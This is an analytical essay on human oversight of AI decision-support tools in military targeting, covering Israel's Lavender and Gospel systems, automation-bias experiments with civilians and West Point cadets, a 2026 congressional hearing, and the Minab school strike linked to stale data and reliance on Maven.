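The 10 per cent figure is the useful one for an officer with a marked name in front of him, because it is the chance that the name is wrong. The same 3,700 people are only about 0.16 per cent of Gaza's residents, so a defender of Lavender could say that it wrongly marked fewer than two residents in a thousand.

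Even a perfect list could lead to a mistaken strike. Checking the sample could show whether Lavender had picked the right people, but not whether they still had their phones weeks later or were at home when the bomb fell. +972 Magazine reports that on several occasions the army bombed a house without the target inside because officers had not verified his location in real time.

### The Israeli military's reply

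In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It said that the database was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, and that analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal definitions. According to the web page, an analyst must look into the basis of a suggestion from the Gospel, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Neither tool may be the sole basis for identifying a target.

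Some of the IDF's response is compatible with what the officers said. A database can store a score for each person, and an officially unconfirmed list becomes a target list if officers treat it as one. The IDF also rejects the claim of "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes". That does not contradict the figure of 37,000, which refers to people marked for possible strikes. Both sides also agree that a person formally approved each target, but this does not establish how much judgement the approval involved.

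The IDF says analysts must examine the evidence independently, but the officers said they had permission to skip this step for junior suspects. Both accounts cannot be true of the same period. A written procedure is weak evidence against the officers, because their complaint is about what happened in practice. The web page also describes current regulations, which the military says it updates as needed, and it first appeared eight months after the reported approval. The officers have produced no order or log that shows the exception. Time-stamped records of when analysts opened each file and what evidence they viewed would do much to settle the disagreement.

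One source said that officers could kill up to 20 civilians with each junior operative in the first weeks, and another said up to 15. The IDF says that it assesses expected harm and military advantage individually for every strike. Staff could have estimated the number of people in each house, as the IDF's account requires, and still applied a fixed limit. But the officers' claim that nobody judged whether each target was worth those deaths does contradict the IDF. B. also said that in the first week staff often didn't count the people in a house at all.

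In its reply, the IDF said it "does not use" AI that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. This is the part of the reply that is hardest to reconcile with other evidence, because it contradicts a Unit 8200 officer's lecture as well as anonymous sources. The officer, who presented the tool for finding new terrorists, said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold", though he also insisted that people made the final decisions. The IDF's statement could be literally true if the army had stopped using that tool by 2024, but the IDF doesn't claim that it had.

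The military's language about the Gospel has changed in a similar way. In November 2023 it described "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", and OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported the military as saying that it was using AI to select many targets in real time. Its later web page says that the Gospel only suggests objects for an analyst to research. The military may have used "produce" loosely to mean "suggest". Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to increase the production of targets. The dispute is mainly about how much work a person does between the system's suggestion and the target's approval.

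### Accounts from 2026

The IDF updated its page on 19 October 2026 but did not change its position. The page still gives no accuracy figures or review times, and it discusses only the Gospel and Lavender, not Where's Daddy.

The legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak discuss their June 2026 paper on Lavender in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org. Like Human Rights Watch, Rehak describes Lavender's method as positive-unlabelled learning. Woodcock says that everyone above the threshold "becomes a target for military strikes", which leaves out the remaining checks that even the critical officers described. Rehak credits independent journalism for what they know about Israel's data on Gaza, so their account is partly an analysis of earlier reporting. The site's introduction says that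 Lavender detects vehicles and other objects in real time. Neither +972 Magazine nor the IDF describes it that way, and the site probably confused Lavender with a computer vision system.

The interview also mentions *Naza*, a documentary directed by Rachel Szor and Yuval Abraham that presents soldiers' accounts of the army's methods and won a special jury prize in Venice. Abraham also wrote both +972 investigations, according to a New Yorker article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The film therefore adds independent support only where it has new witnesses or documents.

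According to TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu*, a newer +972 investigation found that the Israeli army recorded as a terrorist everyone who was killed after an algorithm had marked them. This summary by the Turkish state broadcaster should be read with care, since its headline calls the army genocidal and its text presents B.'s 20 seconds as an average for the whole army. If the finding is right, an audit that compared Lavender's list with the army's own records of the dead would find no errors, even if hundreds of the people on the list had been civil defence workers. Auditors would have to identify a sample of the dead from other evidence, such as employment records and interviews with people who knew them.

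## How much judgement a human approval contains

The Israeli officers and the IDF agree that a person formally approved each target in Gaza, but disagree about what that person had to check first. Official statements about US strikes also leave this unclear. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in spring 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions" (Lyngaas 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). That would be true whether an officer spent an hour or a few seconds on a target's file.

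### Four accounts of human oversight

Hegseth's account is the least demanding. A person with the authority to order a strike has to approve it, and that person and the chain of command answer for the result. A Pentagon official told CNN that responsibility lies with them, "not within the software itself". In the case of the pickup truck on the village track, an officer meets this standard by approving the strike, even if she hasn't opened the video. Formal approval still has some value, because it records who approved the strike and when, and a commander who can't blame the software has a reason to question it.

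The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the international debate on autonomous weapons. According to Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), participants in that debate at first almost always spoke of "human control", often adding "meaningful", and were mainly concerned with the last stage, when a weapon is used. The phrase has since spread to decision support. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice for a congressional hearing, uses the phrase and mentions growing concern that such control is eroding.

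Human control is often described in terms of a loop. An operator in the loop authorises each attack, while one on the loop supervises a system that attacks by itself and may have only a short time to veto an attack. No human is involved when the operator is off the loop. These categories work well enough for a missile battery with several modes, but they can't distinguish a good decision support system from a bad one, because all such systems leave a person in the loop by definition. Bode warns that this person may be "ornamental", giving an appearance of control without affecting the decision.

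Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, offered a stricter standard at the hearing. She said the person making the final decision often lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge what the system recommends. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) calls for "context-appropriate human judgment" on legal grounds, because commanders must weigh the civilian harm they expect against the military advantage. On this view, the officer in the truck case needs access to the original footage, enough time to watch it, and the power to stop the strike. That power depends more on her superiors than on the software, and if they judge her by the number of targets she approves, she may not be able to use it in practice.

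The fourth account spreads judgement over the whole organisation. Blanchard and Bruun describe the decision to use force as a series of interdependent decisions by many people, some made while the system is still being designed. Bode also favours looking at a system's whole life, from research to retirement, and argues that people and software come to share the capacity to decide. Under this account, the engineer who chose the object classes, the tester who accepted an error rate and the commander who set a threshold all exercised judgement over the truck. Each of them has to do the job properly, and somebody has to check that their decisions fit together. Otherwise, the tester may expect the analyst to watch the video while the analyst assumes the tester tried the model on this terrain.

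Neither of the last two standards is sufficient without the other. Even the most careful approving officer can't consider a minibus that the model missed and nobody else looked for. And a well-designed process still needs someone near the end who can stop a strike when the situation on the ground has changed.

### Staff-minutes per target

Of the conditions in the stricter account, time is the easiest to calculate:

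staff-minutes per target = (reviewers × minutes worked) ÷ targets

Kurilla, the retired head of Central Command, said in April 2026 that his command had built a system able to "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours". At 1,000 targets a day, 20 posts staffed continuously would provide 28.8 staff-minutes per target, and 2,000 posts would provide 48 staff-hours.

These figures are notional. The two staffing levels come from the comparison between the Maven exercises and the Iraq war's targeting cell, not from the staff who reviewed targets in Iran. They are numbers of posts rather than people, and keeping 20 posts filled around the clock takes at least 60 people on eight-hour shifts. The formula also assumes that staff only review targets, without handovers, briefings or breaks.

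Many of the targets struck on the first day of a war were also prepared long before it. If 800 of the 1,000 were, and each needs only a five-minute check that nothing has changed, the checks take 4,000 staff-minutes and leave 24,800 for the other 200 targets, or 124 minutes each. This calculation applies less to later days, when the prepared list runs down. It may also apply less to Kurilla's figure. If by "dynamically" he meant the dynamic targeting of unexpected targets, staff could not have prepared those files months earlier, though he may have used the word loosely.

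An average of 28.8 staff-minutes is not obviously too short, but it is an upper limit on the average attention available, and staff may use far less. The 20-second reviews reported from Gaza would use about 1 per cent of that time. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think the reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong, and attribute the outcome to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. If they are right, the important judgement was the earlier choice of a confidence threshold, and the length of each review reveals little about that choice.

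The same formula gives the number of reviewers a rule would need. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle. At ten minutes for each of four stages, each target would take 40 staff-minutes to review. For 1,000 targets a day, that means about 28 posts, or 84 people in three shifts. If a careful review took an hour at each stage, the command would need about 167 posts and 500 people. Five hundred people is a quarter of the Iraq cell's reported staff, so a command that can strike 1,000 targets a day could probably find the staff, though it would lose part of the staff savings that made the software attractive.

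### Experiments on automation bias

Giving reviewers enough time doesn't help if they simply agree with the software. Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong recommendation. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when an analyst never looks for a minibus the system didn't flag. The opposite failure, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a system's output despite good evidence that it is reliable.

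Telling staff to distrust the machine is not a safe general rule, because both accepting and rejecting automated output may have led to deaths. In 2003, errors in the Patriot air defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people, in units whose established practice was to default to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

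The largest experiment on a military task used civilians. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn recruited about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, a "team member" then offered an identification, and the participant could keep or change their first answer.

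The researchers randomised whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was described as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether it was correct. A ninth condition offered no advice. Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding.

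Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Participants had good reason to want help, because on average they got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right (53 per cent) in a task with two possible answers. Deferring to a tested system is sensible for someone who does little better than chance. The study is therefore good evidence about who relies on advice, but weaker evidence about how often people rely on it too much.

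Horowitz and Kahn argued that civilians could stand in for military staff because there was no reason to expect the two groups to perform this task differently, and because fairly junior personnel would do it in practice. They later tested that assumption with Samotin by giving the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. Of 529 cadets invited, 236 took part, for bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of a course. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

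| Measure | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer after advice, all conditions | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Changed answer, advice described as extensively tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer, advice described as still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

In the paper's summary statistics, the overall rates of change are about twice as high, at 23 and 14 per cent, but the cadets still changed their answers much less often. Whether the advice came from AI or a human made little difference to them.

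Kahn and colleagues looked for actual errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. The civilians followed wrong advice in 9 per cent of 1,592 trials. That total is about what one would expect if it includes every easier round with AI advice, right or wrong. If it does, and half the advice was wrong, the civilians followed about 18 per cent of the wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias and suggest that their training may be the reason, though they acknowledge that they can't prove this.

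Skill could explain much of the difference. The cadets were far better than the civilians at recognising aircraft in the practice rounds, and people who are sure of the right answer have less reason to change it. The two surveys were also done three years apart, and AI tools became much more familiar in that time. In addition, 72 per cent of the cadets were men, against 43 per cent of the civilians. A fairer test of the effect of training would compare cadets and civilians who did equally well in the practice rounds.

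Civilians are thus a poor guide to how often trained staff defer to software. The cadets are a better one, but they were students doing a 12-minute survey in which mistakes had no consequences. Staff in a targeting cell may spend months with a system that is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Advice that is wrong half the time may keep participants more alert than a good tool would. Bode also notes that people defer more under the kind of pressure typical of war. Both points suggest that the experiments understate the problem, though experience and the fear of killing the wrong people could make staff defer less.

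Interface design can help somewhat. Romeo and Conti (2025), also cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs make users verify an output independently. Explanations are less reliable because they can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding. In the truck's case, an interface could ask the officer to classify the vehicle from the raw video before it shows the model's label. This would take a minute or two per target and leave a record of how often the officer and the model disagree.

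### What the reviewer never sees

Even a reviewer with no automation bias works with what the system presents. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". In their example, analysts receive a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm. This is more information than many human briefings contain, but every item on the screen influences the choice.

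The software's ranking determines which candidate targets an officer reviews. If she has three hours for 40 candidates and spends 15 minutes on each, she will review only the top 12. When she rejects one, the next comes from the same list, ranked by the same criteria. If those criteria favour targets that are easy to confirm over those that matter more, her review won't correct that, however careful it is.

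Omitted options are harder to notice. Suppose an analyst asked the system only for options available immediately. It offers three ways to strike the pickup tonight, all with aircraft already overhead, and leaves out waiting until the truck has left the village. The officer can compare the three carefully and choose the least harmful, and the log will record that a human weighed alternatives. Blanchard and Bruun point out that risks of this kind may come from a design choice, not a technical fault or a user's mistake. A test that looks only for wrong answers would miss them.

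Displayed confidence can also influence well-trained people. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the source had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, since the cadets had no other information about the source's reliability. But the advice was randomly correct or incorrect, so the description was unrelated to its accuracy, and a false assurance would presumably have worked just as well. In a real system, a high score from a model with no training data from the local terrain could mislead an attentive officer because she takes confidence scores seriously.

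Dorsey is most concerned about the estimate of civilian harm. Some militaries set a cutoff for expected civilian casualties, above which a strike needs approval from a higher level. An estimate below the cutoff doesn't settle whether the strike is legal, because four deaths could be excessive for one pickup truck and acceptable for a missile about to be launched at a city. But an officer who sees an estimate of four when the cutoff is five may feel that the question is settled. Dorsey fears that software will reduce this legal judgement to arithmetic. She also says that the trend towards numbers began before AI, and that speed and scale make it worse. Removing AI would therefore leave the cutoff in place.

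Human staff also influence a commander's choices. A briefing officer ranks targets, leaves out options and sounds more certain than he is. But the commander can ask him why he didn't suggest waiting, and learn something from his hesitation. His habits affect only the briefings he gives, whereas a ranking rule may apply to every list in a theatre. A rule is easier to examine than a habit, though, if somebody outside the targeting team can see it.

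### The hearing of 16 September 2026

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, discussed these questions at its hearing on military AI. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) quotes Mysyshyn's main point, that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said that AI had shortened decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and doubted that one person supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA argued that this speed makes it hard to tell whether anyone exercised real discernment before a strike.

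The commission opened with a story from Kirkuk in 2004. Two young men were firing a machine gun from a car when Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader, made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison's decision is a good example of judgement that no rule about armed men would have produced. The story is weaker as an argument about AI in targeting, because an analyst watching drone video can't make eye contact with anyone, with or without AI. But Ellison also had a moment to look for himself and the authority to stop his soldiers, and those conditions are also relevant to targeting.

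Other witnesses cared less about the moment of approval. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted policymakers to ask whether a system relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. He said that a small change in the input to a statistical system can produce a very different output. Reviewers' experience with past cases may therefore not prepare them for a new failure.

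Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace warned against blaming AI for everything. He said it can help verify intelligence and detect changes in images, and that if commanders have decided how much civilian harm is acceptable, it works within limits that humans set. Mysyshyn similarly said that AI would not correct a human assumption that certain demographic traits make someone a lawful target. Both arguments support the organisational account of oversight, because an officer with plenty of time could still apply a bad rule faithfully.

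The five witnesses listed in the commission's notice are Feldstein, Chapa and three people from advocacy or research organisations that work on rights and governance. None represented the Pentagon or a contractor, so the case for current practice has to come from other sources.

### Whether the time saved goes to judgement

Defenders of current practice can reply that AI gives people more time to think. Adm. Brad Cooper, Kurilla's successor, said in a March 2026 video that AI tools sift data in seconds so that leaders can "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). Blanchard and Bruun argue more explicitly that filtering spares users from reviewing material by hand and gives them the opportunity for "higher-order thinking".

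The second half of the reply is that established procedures keep people responsible. Commanders must limit civilian casualties as far as feasible, whatever technology they use, and military lawyers, called judge advocates, advise them. Gary Corn, a former lawyer for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told CNN that investigators looking into a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and any AI behind it. A commander who expects that question has a strong incentive to find out where a recommendation came from.

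The claim about time is plausible, but it depends on how many targets staff handle. Suppose 20 posts, staffed around the clock, used to process 100 targets a day. Each target got 288 staff-minutes, 200 for gathering data and 88 for judgement. AI then cuts the gathering to 20 minutes. If the command still handles 100 targets a day, each gets 268 minutes of judgement, about three times as much as before. If it handles 1,000, each gets 28.8 minutes in total, which leaves 8.8 for judgement. In this example, staff have more time to judge each target than they had without AI only if they handle fewer than about 267 a day.

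The numbers are invented, but commanders do face this trade-off and have reasons to choose volume. Cooper promises decisions that are both better and faster. Kurilla presented the rise in the number of strikes as an achievement, though Lyngaas notes that more data also created a need for more people to review and approve targets. The reply holds if the number of reviewers grew in proportion to the number of targets. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, expects the need for legal experts to grow at every stage. By the same formula, five lawyers' posts and 1,000 targets would allow 7.2 minutes per target.

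Responsibility doesn't show that judgement took place either. An officer can be fully responsible for a strike she approved without reading the file, and a doctrinal requirement to read it doesn't prove that she did. Supporting the reply therefore requires evidence of what reviewers do, most of which the software could record automatically.

| Claim | Record that would test it | Result that would count against it |
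|---|---|---|
| AI frees time for judgement | Times at which reviewers opened each source, with daily counts of targets and reviewers, before and after AI | Less time on original evidence per target |
| Reviewers can refuse | Rejections with reasons, and what happened to each rejected target | Rejected targets that return unchanged and get approved |
| Reviewers catch errors | Results for false nominations planted in exercises | Most of the planted errors approved |
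| Lawyers review the AI's contribution | The version of the file the lawyer saw, including AI labels and original sources | Files that present AI output as established fact |

Planting false nominations among real ones is probably the best test of human approval, because it measures what the approval adds. Suppose exercise staff plant 50 false nominations in a set of 1,000. One group of reviewers might catch 40 and another only ten, even if both work the same hours and sign off in the same way. Staff would also have to count the genuine targets that reviewers wrongly reject, because a team could otherwise score well by rejecting everything.

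Feldstein wants similar evidence from real operations. He asked for the Pentagon to collect data and review strikes afterwards to establish whether AI-assisted systems identified the intended targets and whether errors contributed to civilian casualties. Klasing proposed that the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on civilian casualties say whether AI was involved, which the law does not specifically require. In March, more than 120 House Democrats had asked whether, if the military uses AI, its output is "subject to human review and at what point". Confirming that humans review the output would mean little without saying when, since a review after the ranking is a different check from a review before it.

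The Pentagon may not have all the records needed to measure how carefully people review AI output before approving it. According to Hehir's critical commentary *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (2026), the department was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024 and answered that it could not determine whether AI had been used. If that is true, nobody could reconstruct how long a reviewer spent on the AI's output in those cases. Secrecy is a smaller obstacle than missing data, because auditors with security clearances could read the logs and publish only totals, such as the median review time and the share of planted errors caught.

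## The Minab school strike and checks nobody had assigned

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children by the most widely reported count. In September, officials told Bloomberg that an unreleased Pentagon investigation had found that some Central Command staff expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that this was not its responsibility. Whereas the Israeli officers who stopped examining evidence on junior suspects said the army had approved the change, Central Command staff seem to have relied on software for a check that nobody had assigned to it.

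### What is public about the strike

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 175. In March, Defense One gave the highest figure, and Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reported at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. According to Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab*, the local prosecutor later counted 156, including 120 pupils. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, lists the others as 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician, which brings the total to 155, one fewer than the prosecutor's count. Shalev also reports that independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Most later reports give the same figure for children.

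The missiles were almost certainly American. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military investigation pointed to US forces (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. In May, according to Shalev, Adm. Brad Cooper of Central Command conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Officials cited by Bloomberg said that two missiles hit the school, while Tehran Times says at least three did.

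The missiles seem to have hit the building that planners had chosen. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and it rejected the possibility that an attack on the neighbouring military facility had hit the school by accident (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). This conclusion about where the missiles were aimed does not show that planners knew the building was a school.

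The Pentagon has still not published its own explanation. It began a full investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the military delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. In June, senators tried to block Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until he submitted the report, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials had considered the investigation nearly complete for several months, but that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the midterms at the earliest.

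A House bill would require the Pentagon to give a committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. The deadline is weak because the 30 days start only when the investigation ends, and a Pentagon official told the paper that it was "ongoing". The causes were still officially unexplained on 22 November, according to an article in The Atlantic summarised in 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026).

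Most of what the public knows about the findings therefore comes from what officials told reporters, and much of that comes from a single Bloomberg investigation. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* both retell it. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* credits the same findings to the Washington Post, but its quotation from Palantir is identical, so it is probably retelling the Bloomberg article too, not confirming it independently.

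### How a school kept a military label

The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Amnesty International examined satellite images and found that a wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Military Times. An IRGC naval installation remained less than 100 yards away. Later images showed separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. Bloomberg dated the visible changes to about 2017, which roughly fits Amnesty's dates. The school could also be identified without satellite images, because it had its own website and was active on social media.

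In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed some of the changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as an IRGC facility when the war began. The Decoder, drawing on a Los Angeles Times report, describes the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures.

It is unclear what the analyst wrote. The Decoder's headline implies that the note identified a school, but its article and The New Indian Express describe an analyst who noticed changes at the site. A note about a new wall would have given a targeting officer a reason to look again, while a note that the building was now a primary school should have taken it off any target list.

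Central Command then created the target's coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to CNN sources cited by Military Times. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise the more than 1,000 targets for the first day.

The officials also pointed to cuts in civilian-protection staff. The cuts presumably affected civilian harm mitigation, the work of mapping civilian presence around a target and looking for less harmful ways to attack it. Hindustan Times' account of the findings mentions no review of the school by such staff before the strike.

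Classification and validation, two of the eight tasks in the targeting process, had clearly gone wrong. This could have happened without a vision model misreading an image, since the building was real and "IRGC facility" had once been a fair description of the site. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that this was "almost definitely a strike on the [given] coordinates" and that the main problem was how close the military object was to the school. He had no inside knowledge, and his first point fits the evidence better than his second. The building got its label because it had shared a site with the base, but if planners aimed at the building itself, they would have struck it even a mile away, as long as it had the same label.

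### The warning that staff expected

According to the officials, some Central Command staff relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, which they expected to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. If so, this was scope creep through heavier reliance, as when a planner takes "no detections" in a video clip as proof that a street is empty. But the video filter has at least searched the clip, while Maven may not have checked its records for outdated intelligence at all.

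Suppose an officer opens the file on a building and sees "IRGC facility" with no warning beside it. The lack of a warning is some evidence that the record is current, but only if the software compares every record with recent images. The screen looks the same whether or not it does, so the officer has to know beforehand what the software checks.

Her mistake would be an easy one to make. A user could reasonably assume that software which combines so many sources also compares them.

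Flagging bad intelligence can mean at least three different jobs. The simplest is to mark any record that nobody has reviewed for, say, a year, which requires only the date of the last review. Another is to find records that contradict each other. At Minab, that would have required Maven to read both the targeting database and the system that held the 2019 note, and it is unclear whether it could. The third is to compare old and new images of the site. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites military experts who said it was unclear whether anyone had requested that comparison. Without it, Semafor argues, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military. Staff who expected Maven to catch problems could have meant any of these jobs.

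Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This and what the officials said could both be true, because software can work as designed while its users expect it to do something else.

Palantir's statement addresses responsibility but doesn't establish what the software could do. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that platforms of this kind already include functions that flag how recent the data is and prompt further verification, for instance with newer images. If Maven did work from outdated data, the institute considers this a preventable failure to configure the platform. On that view, the check existed and staff wrongly assumed that somebody had switched it on. But the institute is describing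 such platforms in general, and Palantir built new tools for this purpose after the strike, so the version in use on 28 February probably lacked at least some of these functions.

Maven's contract and training material could show whether anyone had assigned the check. If the contract required Maven to flag old records, staff were right to expect it, and the failure was in how the system was delivered or configured. If only an instructor or a sales demonstration had implied it, staff had some reason to expect the check, but nobody had formally assigned it. If none of these mentioned it, staff had assumed it. Emelia Probasco's remark that Maven had lacked formal training makes such an assumption plausible.

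The officials' account also attributes the expectation only to "some" Central Command staff, who may not include anyone who worked on the school strike. A planner under investigation has an obvious reason to say that he thought the software would catch the mistake.

### Bad data, reliance on AI, staff cuts and haste

Accurate data would almost certainly have prevented the strike. If the database had listed the building as a primary school, staff would have had no reason to nominate it as an IRGC facility. This is the strongest argument for the view of former military officials who told Semafor in March that people, not AI, were to blame. They pointed to stale data that people had curated and fed into Maven.

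Any large database contains errors, and validation exists to catch them. If 1 per cent of the entries behind 1,000 targets were out of date, ten targets would be wrong on the first day. Bad data explains how the school got onto the target list, but not why nobody had removed it by the morning of the strike. Connecting the two systems might not have been enough, because someone would still have had to read the 2019 note, believe it and change the label.

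It is much harder to say what would have happened if nobody had expected Maven to find errors. A validator who knew that the software checked nothing might have asked for a recent image and seen the playground. Or he might have opened the same database entry, read "IRGC facility" and approved the target, as he could have done with a paper file. The label was already wrong in 2019, before the Army began its Maven exercises, so reliance on the system can explain only why the error survived later checks. "Humans, not AI" and "over-reliance on AI" are also compatible explanations, because both can describe a person who didn't look.

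Maven may have contributed in other ways. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, senior US officials said that the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. It could have moved the school up a list, or led to the school's inclusion by letting staff process so many targets in one day, but there is no public evidence that it did either. The New Indian Express stresses that available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* adds that, contrary to early reports, a chatbot such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive role in selecting targets.

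Civilian harm mitigation staff might have caught the error because they start from different evidence. Targeting officers ask what the enemy keeps at a site, while mitigation staff ask who lives, works or studies nearby, and a search for schools in Minab could have led them to the website. They might still not have reached this building. To review 1,000 targets in ten working days, ten specialists would each have had to check ten targets a day, which allows 48 minutes per target in an eight-hour day. That is enough time to find a school, but the check would have helped only if somebody had given them the list and had the authority to act on their answer. The reported findings do not make clear how many of these staff the command had lost, or whether any of them would have worked on this target.

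More time would have helped only if someone had used it to look at new evidence. The database entry had stayed wrong for years when nobody was rushing, so another week of preparation might have ended with the same approval. But the target was a building and could not be moved, so planners could have left it out of the first day's strikes until someone had examined a current image. Waiting would have done little military harm unless planners believed that something inside was important and easy to move.

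The effects of haste, staff cuts and reliance on AI are hard to separate because each makes the others worse. A short deadline gives staff a reason to trust the software, and fewer specialists means fewer people who might object. Removing just one of these factors might have saved the school, but the evidence now public is not enough to show that. The Pentagon's report could help answer this if it includes who last reviewed the target, when, and which images and records they opened.

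### The tool Palantir added

After the strike came to light, Palantir built new tools to "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target", according to a source quoted by Bloomberg. The tools are also supposed to flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that people may have missed. The Decoder also reports that AI is supposed to close the gaps the investigation exposed. Palantir, which supplies Maven, is thus offering to perform a check that staff had wrongly believed Maven already did. Maven's role had apparently expanded by drift before, but this expansion is planned, at least on Palantir's side. It is not public who in the Pentagon, if anyone, approved the new task.

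There is a good case for the tool. If staff already expect the system to catch stale intelligence, it should actually do so. The tool could also check far more records than people can. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war. Spending half an hour reviewing the intelligence behind each one would take 6,500 hours, or about 41 working days for 20 people. Software could search for old dates and conflicting entries overnight, and repeat the search whenever new images arrived. The weeks a colleague had spent developing a target would not influence its results.

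The tool's usefulness depends on the records it can reach. If it cannot reach the system where an analyst left a note, it will miss the conflict just as Maven's users did, and the file will look as though it has passed a second review. Connecting the systems is therefore the more important repair, though it is less impressive to demonstrate. The tool also needs to show which checks it has not done. A label such as "no image since 2016" would be more useful to an officer than an empty space beside the target's name.

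Greater trust in a tool could also cancel the gain from using it. Suppose that ten of 1,000 targets are wrong, that careful reviewers catch seven of them, and that a tool catches six of every ten errors. Without the tool, three wrong targets remain. With it, about one remains if reviewers stay careful and their misses are unrelated to the tool's. If reviewers relax because they have the tool and catch only two of every ten errors, about three remain (10 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 3.2), slightly more than without it. The reviewer and the tool may both start from the same database entry, so their misses are probably related and the estimate of one is optimistic.

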